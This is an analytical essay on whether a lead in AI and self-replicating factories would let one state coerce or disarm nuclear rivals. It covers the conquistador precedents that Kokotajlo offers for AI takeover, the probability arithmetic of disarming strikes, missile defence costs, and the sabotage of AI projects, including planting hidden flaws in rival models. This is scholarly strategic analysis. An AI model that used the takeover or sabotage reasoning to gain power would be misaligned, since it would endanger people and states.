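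The side with the larger arsenal might not win a crisis, because a target that knows about the arsenal and isn't willing to face it can give way early. Those that stay in the crisis tend to care a great deal about the outcome. A target can't take a surprise weapon into account in this way. Japan's leaders could not have allowed for the atomic bomb when they went to war in 1941, so its appearance changed their calculation. But the United States had already used the bomb on Hiroshima, Japan had lost most of its navy, and the Soviet Union attacked it within days. State A might also surprise B with a new kind of weapon, though thousands of new factories would be harder to hide.

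Paul Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019) studies states without nuclear weapons that confronted nuclear opponents, including the Soviet Union in 1946–1948, China in the 1950s, Egypt in its wars with Israel and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In his account, their leaders took nuclear weapons seriously and tried to keep each conflict too limited for their opponents to find using them worthwhile. In 1973, for example, Egypt attacked Israeli forces in the occupied Sinai but did not try to conquer Israel. Avey argues that weak states can limit a conflict this way more easily than strong ones, because a strong enemy is more likely to threaten the nuclear state's survival.

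B would find that strategy harder if A had millions of drones and robots. A could use a few drones to answer a minor provocation at a border post, which no country would answer with an atomic bomb. Robots might also take and hold a city without destroying it. The nuclear record may therefore understate what a manufacturing lead could win through threats, because nuclear weapons are unusually hard to use.

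### Cortés, Pizarro and the argument from conquest

People who think a modest lead can be enough often point to the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century. In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and two years later the Aztec empire had fallen. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo credits their success partly to better technology and partly to diplomatic and strategic skill, which he thinks the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests.

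Mike Treder makes a much stronger claim in *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* (2006), that no nation without nanotechnology could resist one that had it. He takes the geographer Jared Diamond's list of Spanish advantages, which includes steel weapons, ships, writing and resistance to disease, and matches them with things nanotechnology might provide. If 169 Spaniards could overwhelm an army of 80,000 in a day, he suggests, a small country with molecular factories might defeat the United States.

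The battle he describes was really an ambush. The emperor, Atahualpa, came to meet the Spaniards in the town of Cajamarca with several thousand mostly unarmed attendants, while the bulk of his army stayed outside. Pizarro's men killed many of the attendants and took Atahualpa hostage. His generals held back because an attack might have gotten him killed. The technology mattered, since men on horseback with steel swords could kill so many people quickly, but it also mattered that Atahualpa's orders held the empire together.

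The empire was also badly divided. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar, and some of Huáscar's supporters welcomed the Spaniards. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, fought on the Spanish side. An epidemic may have caused the civil war by killing the previous emperor, though historians disagree about what he died of. Before reading up on the subject, Kokotajlo predicted in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that disease had mattered mostly by reducing the number of native troops and starting the civil war.

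Capturing the Inca emperor did not complete the Spanish conquest. In 1536 an Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco for months and destroyed several relief forces in the mountains, where horses were less useful. The last independent Inca state survived until 1572.

The order of events in Mexico makes it easier to separate the causes. Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in November 1519, before smallpox reached the city. He already had steel, horses and guns, and he seized the emperor, Moctezuma. The following summer the inhabitants drove him out and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox struck that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. Cortés came back in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards, a small fleet of ships built for the lake around the city, and a very large native army. The city fell after a siege of nearly three months.

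A comment below Kokotajlo's talk, published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. With 900 Spaniards, that would mean a force of about 45,000, within the wide range of historians' estimates. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and had their own reasons for fighting. Much of the written evidence comes from the Spaniards, who had little reason to share the credit and, according to Gardiner in *The Aztec Empire*, presented their conquest as a just war.

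Readers of Kokotajlo's original essay objected that disease, not technology or cunning, had decided these wars. He replied that Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease, and that the Aztecs and Incas would still have far outnumbered the invaders after losing 90% of their population. A critic answered that a society that had lost so many people might not be able to organise any defence. The 90% figure is partly irrelevant to Mexico, since the population took decades to fall that far. By 1521, smallpox had killed leaders and weakened the Aztec capital just before the siege.

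With Portuguese ships and guns, Afonso de Albuquerque captured harbours such as Goa and Malacca, and Portugal could control trade between them. But Portugal did not conquer the large states inland, and Albuquerque's attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

Kokotajlo explains the role of allies better in the talk than in the original essay. He describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing in allies for the next battle. An attacker can then start small and win without extraordinary weapons. But the outcome then depends heavily on the victims' politics. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture. They learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their land for about three centuries. Other expeditions found no empire to take over, and Kokotajlo says that several starved.

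### What made the difference

| | American monopoly, 1945–1949 | Mexico, 1519–1521 | Peru, from 1532 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | Enormous in one weapon; the Soviet army was stronger in Europe | Steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships | Much the same as in Mexico |
| Number of weapons | Too few bombs until about 1948 | A few hundred soldiers, later about 900 | Fewer than 200 soldiers, then reinforcements |
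| Reach | A few dozen bombers that depended on foreign bases | An army and ships at the capital | Soldiers within arm's length of the emperor |
| Local partners | Allies in Western Europe, almost none inside the Soviet Union | Tens of thousands of native troops | One side of a civil war and several subject peoples |
| Willingness to use force | Low after August 1945 | Very high | Very high |

The gap in a single weapon doesn't explain the different results, because the atomic bomb was much further ahead of any Soviet weapon than a steel sword was of an Aztec club edged with volcanic glass. But the Soviet Union could respond with a large army within reach of America's allies, while the Aztecs and Incas had no way to threaten Spain.

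A shortage of weapons and limited reach severely constrained the United States. Self-replicating factories could remove the shortage if they doubled fast enough. Cortés and Pizarro made up for their small numbers with allies. State A might need fewer allies if machines could do their work, but if it relied on local partners, it would have to find people in B with a reason to change sides, as Tlaxcala had before Cortés arrived. American planners in 1949 thought that some Soviet citizens hoped to be rid of their government, but expected them to have little effect on the war unless circumstances became much more favourable.

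The conquistadors were also willing to kill and take hostages for wealth and land, and they were too far from Spain for anyone there to restrain them. Truman had to keep the support of voters and allies. A more ruthless American government might have attacked, but by the Harmon committee's estimate, the attack would have killed millions of people and still left a long war to fight.

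## Could a leader overcome a rival's nuclear weapons?

During the American atomic monopoly, the Soviet Union could answer an atomic attack only with its army. Suppose instead that State B has a second-strike capability, meaning that some of its nuclear weapons would survive any first strike by State A, leaving B able to retaliate. B could then destroy A's cities without defeating A's forces. A's drones, however many its factories had made, would protect its cities only if they could find B's missiles before launch or shoot them down in flight.

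The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let a leading state overcome a rival's nuclear weapons (*One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). His main example is North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace used the same example in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours. They noted that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but can rarely make it give way on anything it cares about.

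North Korea is an imperfect example, though. For the half-century before its first nuclear test in 2006, it relied on its alliance with China and on artillery within range of Seoul, and nobody invaded it. The case shows that a poor nuclear state can resist rich ones, but not how much its nuclear weapons contribute to that resistance.

Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. B can keep bidding even after it has lost every battle. It would accept a very high risk to save its government, but a much lower one to keep a disputed island. With its factories, A could therefore still win territory that B doesn't consider vital, or territory from states without nuclear weapons, as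 Azerbaijan did when it took Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. But to conquer B, A would have to destroy B's nuclear weapons, stop the order to fire them, or intercept them in flight.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If A destroys each of *n* launchers with probability *p*, and the results are independent, the chance that none survives is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 10 survives | None of 100 survives | None of 300 survives |
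|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

If B has 100 launchers and A has a 99% chance of destroying each one, A is still more likely than not to suffer retaliation. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, A needs about a 99.9% chance against each. B can make this harder by building more launchers.

The calculation changes if the launchers survive or fail together. Suppose each launcher still has a 99% chance of being out of action, but they can survive only through an error in A's targeting software that would save all 100. The chance that none survives is then 99% instead of 37%. On average one launcher still survives, but only because there is a 1% chance that A faces the whole arsenal.

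The most important weakness that a rival's launchers share is their reliance on command links. If the rival has 100 launchers and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the leader has a 37% chance of escaping retaliation. An 80% chance of also cutting the links to every launcher raises this to 87%, assuming launchers can't fire without orders. To reach 87% by destroying launchers alone, the leader would need a 99.86% chance of destroying each one.

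Shared failures can hurt A too. If there is a 10% chance that B has completely fooled A's sensors, A's chance of success can't exceed 90%, however good its weapons are. A would also have trouble estimating these probabilities because, as Fearon points out, a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target. An air traffic system is also complex, but its operators can learn from running it every day.

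### Silos

Missiles in underground silos don't move, so A knows where they are and only has to hit them hard enough. Destroying them has become much easier. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. The brief summarises their article on attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities, which is called counterforce, *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017).

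If the shots are independent, firing one modern warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact. Firing three at each would have about an 82% chance of destroying all 200. With 1985 warheads, the same chance would have required more than 70 per silo.

Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads, or in some cases conventional ones. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), an article for AI Frontiers, suggests that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks this could weaken the moral objection to such a strike. The lower death toll is more plausible for strikes on remote silos than for strikes on missiles whose position A knows only roughly, because A might have to bombard a wide area to be sure of hitting those missiles.

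B's simplest way to protect its silo-based missiles is to launch them before A's warheads arrive. B would have to decide quickly, since a missile fired from a nearby submarine on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. With this policy, a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

### Submarines

Submarines are much harder to attack, because A has to find them first. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so A would have to find every one.

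Pimpale describes how AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and radar satellites that look for traces of a wake on the surface. He would add satellites with lasers that might detect submarines down to 200 metres, although they need clear weather. Because satellites would see a submarine only now and then, he thinks underwater drones would have to follow it.

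A lead in manufacturing could help a great deal, since A would need enormous numbers of drones. Suppose it wants to watch 30 million square miles of ocean and each drone can cover a square ten kilometres across. That takes nearly 780,000 drones. If A makes 1,000 in the first year and doubles output every year, it will have enough in the tenth year, or in the tenth month if it makes 1,000 in the first month and doubles output monthly. But most underwater drones can't stay at sea for long, so A would also need spares, charging stations and a way for the drones to report without being detected.

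B has cheaper ways to respond. It can jam A's sensors, sabotage those near its own coast, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. It could also use drones that imitate its submarines, an idea from a Modern War Institute essay. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow.

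Lieber and Press note that in some periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. The Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, in Winter-Levy's view, the United States was never close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think American submarines were vulnerable. Lieber and Press may be right about Soviet submarines and their critics right about American ones, which are quieter and have direct access to two oceans. A leader's ability to find a rival's submarines might therefore depend as much on the rival's coastline as on the leader's technology.

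*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment.

The tenfold figure is an illustrative assumption. Even a century of research might not make submarines easy to find, and B could use faster research to make its submarines quieter. The most specific possibility in the paper is a very sensitive magnetic detector made from superconductors that work at higher temperatures than today's. AI has shown some promise in the search for such materials, but according to Pruet and colleagues, "no breakthroughs have been confirmed".

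Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. If he is right, B could lose all its silos and still have enough warheads to destroy A's cities.

### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. The trucks can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting, and move at night or under cloud cover. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Satellites, drones and data processing have improved greatly since then.

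AI is better suited to this problem than to the search for submarines. The United States already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so pictures are available for training a recognition system. Faster analysis would also reduce the area A has to attack. Half an hour after A last saw it, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres, if it isn't confined to roads. After three minutes, the area is about 13 square kilometres. This hundredfold reduction could determine whether A has enough warheads.

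B can enlarge the area again by driving faster, since doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in. B can also cover roads with netting and build decoys. If A can't distinguish 100 real launchers from 900 fakes, it has to attack all 1,000. Netting and decoys don't require advanced technology, so B could use them even if it were years behind in AI. During a crisis, B could also shoot down some of A's satellites and move its trucks while A had less surveillance coverage.

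Fearon reports a stronger claim by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, that combining data from so many sensors may be mathematically intractable for any computer, especially if B is trying to deceive the sensors. Winter-Levy says he might not go that far. A would only need a solution good enough for B's actual forces on a particular day, not a perfect one for every possible case, so mathematical limits on the general problem are weak protection for B. Deception protects B more, because A can never be sure it has seen through all of B's tricks.

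### Cutting the links

A could leave the weapons intact and try to stop the order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 systems by Lalwani's count, and more than 250 according to the Modern War Institute essay. These include warning satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

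Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks that A is unlikely to take over B's warning systems outright, but that flaws found by AI might let A confuse or delay them. If A could delay B's response by an hour, A's missiles would have time to arrive. But A's hackers would need to stay inside B's network until the attack, and B might discover them. The hackers also couldn't test their software on the real system without risking a war, so they would have to practise on a copy built from whatever they knew about it.

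B can disconnect its most important computers from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. Some communications must still travel by radio or cable, so disconnection can't remove every weakness. Fearon argues that even a successful hack would be temporary. A would still have to destroy the weapons, or overthrow B's government, before B's communications came back.

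A bigger problem for A is that a launcher without orders may still fire. Each British missile submarine carries a letter of last resort from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia reportedly still has it. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an enemy attack endangered its command system.

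In the earlier calculation, an 80% chance of cutting the links raised A's chance of escaping retaliation to 87%. Against submarines whose captains have standing orders to fire, cutting the links would not help A and might even cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent. These orders protect B but also raise the risk of accidents, since a captain could mistake a broken radio link for the destruction of the government.

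### Intercepting what survives

With a missile defence, A's first strike could be less thorough. If A destroys each of 100 single-warhead missiles with 99% probability and intercepts 90% of the survivors, its chance of avoiding any nuclear explosion rises from 37% to 90%. Submarines make this much harder. If one boat with 200 warheads survived, a defence that stopped 90% of them would still let about 20 through.

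According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, the United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect it from intercontinental missiles, and an attack of even moderate size would overwhelm them. Golden Dome, the much larger system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would include interceptors on satellites to hit missiles during the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when the engines are still burning.

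In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system meeting the terms of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The largest expense would be 7,800 satellites, at about $720 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. Together they could engage only ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. So many are needed because each has to orbit low enough to reach its target in minutes, and most are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. At that height they last about five years. CBO concluded that even the full system could not completely stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

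The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says CBO isn't pricing the system he is building. 10News' *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' now estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* notes that CBO itself calls the design it priced illustrative, because the government has released so few details.

Pimpale argues that AI could change the economics of missile defense, which he measures by the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If B can build a missile for $1 million and A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, A spends ten dollars for each of B's and loses the spending race. But if AI does most of A's engineering and paperwork while B still pays people to do it, A's costs could fall and B's would not. If interceptors cost $100,000, A would spend ten cents for each of B's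 dollars. These figures are illustrative.

The example requires the cost of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and make the two sides' costs equal.

Pimpale's evidence also supports a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their present level. Any further saving would have to come from production and suppliers. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. A star tracker can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. The difference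 is mostly due to the cost of research and testing, which is spread over few sales.

Based on CBO's figures, space interceptors appear to start with a cost ratio far worse than ten to one. At $22 million each, the first 7,800 satellites would cost about $172 billion, or $17 billion for each missile they could engage. Even if each missile cost B $200 million, A would spend about 86 times as much as B. Cutting A's costs tenfold would reduce that to about nine times, and cutting them a hundredfold would make the two sides' costs roughly equal. Other kinds of interceptor may have a better ratio, although those that hit warheads later in flight also have to distinguish them from decoys.

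Self-replicating manufacturing would help with the costs that AI engineering does not remove. Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) reports a CBO estimate that rocket launches have fallen from about 40% of the cost to under 10%, so most of the cost is now in making the satellites and interceptors. A also would not need a favourable cost ratio if it were rich enough. With ten times B's output, it could spend nine dollars for each of B's and still use a smaller share of its economy. In this respect, a manufacturing lead matters more than the North Korean example suggests.

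### Could A finish a shield in time?

Trump originally said that Golden Dome would be fully operational before he left office in January 2029. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that the expected completion date is now 2035. Guetlein has told Congress that he doesn't yet know whether space interceptors can be made affordably in large numbers, and that they won't go into production if they can't.

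A could speed up satellite production. The next table assumes that A starts by making 1,600 satellites a year, about what CBO expects for replacements, and that the number of satellites it needs grows in proportion to the number of missiles.

| Doubling time of production | 7,800 satellites, for ten missiles | 78,000 satellites, for 100 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.5 years | 5.6 years |
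| Four months | 16 months | 29 months |
| One month | 6 months | 9 months |

With a one-year lead, A could finish even the smaller constellation only if production doubled considerably faster than every four months. The real times would be longer, because the figures leave out designing the satellites, launching them and testing the system, and they assume a working production line, which nobody has yet.

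B would see thousands of satellites going up and have time to respond. It might not be able to build many more missiles within a year, but it could add decoys or find other ways to deliver its bombs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean on its own. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia before attacking its airfields. Smuggling bombs would also be extremely dangerous for B, because A might find one and treat it as the start of a war.

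### How many survivors would be enough?

A leader might not insist on destroying every weapon. Winter-Levy describes two views on this. Most academic specialists believe that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be nearly worthless, since the other 10% could still devastate the United States. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes its threats more believable.

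The number of weapons needed to deter A depends on what A wants. Few governments would give up even one city to take over a rival that was leaving them alone. A's leaders might accept more risk if they thought B was about to get the same factories and use them to attack. The chapter *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who believe that even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack. On that view, B's weapons can deter A as long as A can't be certain of destroying them all.

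### A real capability and a feared one

To coerce B by threatening a disarming strike, A must be able to carry one out, and B must believe that it can. A may have this ability without B knowing. Suppose that A's AI finds all of B's mobile launchers in satellite images A already has, so B notices nothing. A could use this discovery in an attack, but it would be hard to use in bargaining. If A threatened B with it, B would learn that its hiding places had failed and could move the launchers or add decoys.

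A's own leaders would also have to believe in the capability. Lalwani imagines telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt it, and even if he believed it, he would have to risk American cities on a system that nobody had tested in war.

B may also fear a strike that A can't carry out. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it works. If B thinks A will soon be able to disarm it, B may build more warheads, prepare to launch on warning or let junior officers fire without orders. It may also try to sabotage A's programme or attack before A finishes it. A would face these dangers without having gained any power over B. But uncertainty about who is ahead could also make both sides more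 cautious about striking first.

Much depends on whether the leader can improve its weapons faster than its rival can protect its nuclear forces, which Winter-Levy considers critical. Lieber and Press expect strong states to keep their nuclear forces safe while weaker ones struggle. A rival twelve months behind would have no time to design a quieter submarine, but it could send more of its existing submarines to sea, scatter its launchers, put out decoys and give its commanders instructions in advance.

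## What can rivals do before the lead is used?

While State A's factories multiply, State B can attack or sabotage them, steal their designs, or bargain with A over how the factories will be used. B has good reason to act soon, since it expects to be weaker next year than it is now. A also has a deadline, because its advantage ends when B gets the same factories. If A is ever going to use force, it will want to do so before then.

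### A promise that nobody can enforce

James Fearon explained in 1995 how an expected shift in power can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off. The side gaining strength can't bind itself to treat the other well later, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory that will yield 10 units of income a year for ten years. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10 units. Each can therefore expect a net gain of 40 units from fighting. Sharing the income equally would give each 50, so both should prefer peace.

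Now suppose that in a year, when 90 units of income will be left, A's factories will have raised its chance of winning to 90%. B could then expect 9 units from a war that would cost it 10, so it would do better to give up the territory without a fight. B can therefore count on at most 10 units from peace, and only if A lets it have all of the first year's income. Fighting today is worth 40 to B. A can promise to keep sharing equally, but B can't enforce the promise once A is stronger.

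The result depends on the size of the shift and on the losses from war. If B's chance of winning fell only from 50% to 45%, B could still expect about 30 from a later war, so A would have to leave it at least that much. With the first year's income added, B would get slightly more than 40 from peace, enough to persuade it not to fight. If each side lost 45 units in a war, as could easily happen between nuclear powers, B could expect only 5 from fighting today, and even the bad peace would be better.

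A faces the same problem near the end of its lead, when B is about to become as strong and can't credibly promise to be peaceful afterwards. The Americans who favoured preventive war in the 1940s reasoned this way.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers whether A could reassure B in advance, where A is the United States, B is China and the lead is in artificial superintelligence (ASI). Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage, because international pressure would no longer work on it. He suggests one possibility, which is that the United States could build a rule into its AI against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have the AI block any attempt to create a successor without the rule. He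 thinks the United States may be unwilling to bind itself so tightly. China would also need some way to check that the real system contained the rule.

### An arms race between near-equals

Gubrud dismissed the idea of a lasting one-sided advantage and worried more about rivals of roughly equal strength. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he argued that self-replicating arms production would make any confrontation between them unstable.

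He imagined assemblers that copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. Within hours, a state could multiply them until it ran short of materials or energy, and it could have finished weapons in about a day. Each generation lost to a late start would roughly double a state's disadvantage, so an hour's delay would leave it behind by sixteen to one. Neither side could safely wait once it suspected the other had begun, and a state with fewer resources might begin early and in secret to compensate.

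Gubrud thought that even without assemblers, AI able to replace people throughout industry and the armed forces could lead to much the same danger, though more slowly. In the Cold War, workers got tired, made mistakes and resisted pointless arms races. These limits would disappear if machines did all the work.

Gubrud also argued that once both sides were heavily armed, their machines would mix at sea and in space, with no border between them. One side could order all its weapons to attack at the same moment, and the other side's warning could travel no faster than light. The more weapons there were, the closer each would be to its nearest enemy and the less time the victim would have to react. He thought borders on land would be dangerous too, though missiles would still need some time to cross them.

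A replicator that copies itself in fifteen minutes is speculative, and without it there is much less pressure to start early. If robot factories double their capacity every year, a side that starts a month late falls only about 6% behind. If they double every month, the same delay leaves it with half its rival's capacity. That is a good reason to worry, but its government would still have a few days to think.

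B would also have more warning than Gubrud allowed for. Satellites can detect the mines, power stations and chip plants that robot factories need, but they can't show whether a new plant will make tractors or missiles. Gubrud expected that states able to make huge numbers of weapons cheaply would not hold back for long, so B might treat the plants themselves as a threat.

Gubrud's case for striking first is strongest where forces are in close contact, and weaker if either side has weapons elsewhere that it can use to retaliate. He accepted that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very advanced, and he doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large arsenal. He thought a state that fell behind might build far more warheads.

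An attack would also have to reach the factories, because those that survived could replace the lost weapons. Destroying half of A's capacity sets A back by one doubling. If A is a year ahead and its capacity doubles yearly, that cancels its whole lead. If its capacity doubles monthly, B would have to destroy all but one part in 4,096 to cancel the same lead. B therefore has most to gain from attacking while A has only a few factories, but at that point B also knows least about what they will become.

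Gubrud proposed that states let treaty partners monitor their territory, so everyone could see that nobody was mass-producing weapons. He thought they would have to set this up in peacetime, since a serious crisis would give them a reason to withdraw. Inspectors would have months to discover cheating with yearly doubling, but a state with fifteen-minute replicators could expel them in the morning and have a new arsenal the next day.

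### Sabotaging AI projects

Data centres make better targets than self-replicating factories because they can't replace their own chips. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence. They called the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

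A state might begin with cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training runs and escalate to missile strikes on its data centres. The sabotage would come before any attack by the rival and aim to stop the project, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

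The proposal combines a prediction that states will behave like this anyway with advice on making that behaviour less dangerous, and people often confuse the two. Under the advice, rivals would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, agree on a ladder of escalating responses, put data centres far from cities and eventually let each other inspect them. The clearest trigger for a response would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems.

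A rival can sabotage a breakthrough only if it sees the breakthrough coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that governments could easily miss it. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph those. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. China would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories. The Modern War Institute essay on nuclear deterrence also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold in time.

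False alarms could be as dangerous as missed breakthroughs. Suppose one rival project in twenty is dangerously close to superintelligence, and spies correctly identify nine in ten of both the dangerous projects and the harmless ones. Out of 200 projects, they would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 19 of the 190 harmless ones. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false, so a government that attacked every flagged project would mostly hit ordinary data centres.

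Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that agreed inspections would improve visibility. They also point out that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence, which should leave time to respond. The first point is fair, but it supports the proposal's advice better than its prediction, because states that can't see what their rivals are doing may fail to act.

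It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a determined state from making progress. The leader could move its computers underground or spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest data centres use too much power and give off too much heat to bury easily, that their chips come through fragile supply chains and that most laboratories have lax security. Delaney adds that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or claim to have done so. The American military might then be unwilling to trust its own AI with anything important.

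Even reliable sabotage might not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having rivals destroy it, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures. The extra spending might slow the state down, but to make it stop, its rivals would have to credibly threaten something worse than the loss of the programme.

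*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line. AI improves gradually, so the leader could add a little computing power at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. They note that no rival has brought down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattacks would bring military retaliation. Early, limited sabotage could also show the leader where its rival's limits are. This seems right for limited sabotage but not for missile strikes on a nuclear-armed country, because the leader has good reason to think its rival would rather not launch them.

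### What the IAPS analysis adds

Delaney reduces the prediction to three premises and gives each a rough probability. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If the attacks would cause that delay, he estimates a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%.

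His numbers also imply probabilities for the other outcomes, which he doesn't list:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to become powerless | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

So sabotage leads to American restraint in three cases for every two in which it leads to continued confrontation between nuclear powers. These figures are one analyst's guesses. If each premise were ten percentage points less likely, the 25% would fall to 15%, and if each were ten points more likely, it would rise to 39%.

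Delaney has doubts about the second premise, mostly because attacks on American soil could bring fierce retaliation and because striking a rival's civilian AI projects is far outside normal behaviour between states. China has a strong motive to protect its sovereignty, but it might also decide that it could keep up by copying, in which case it wouldn't need to attack.

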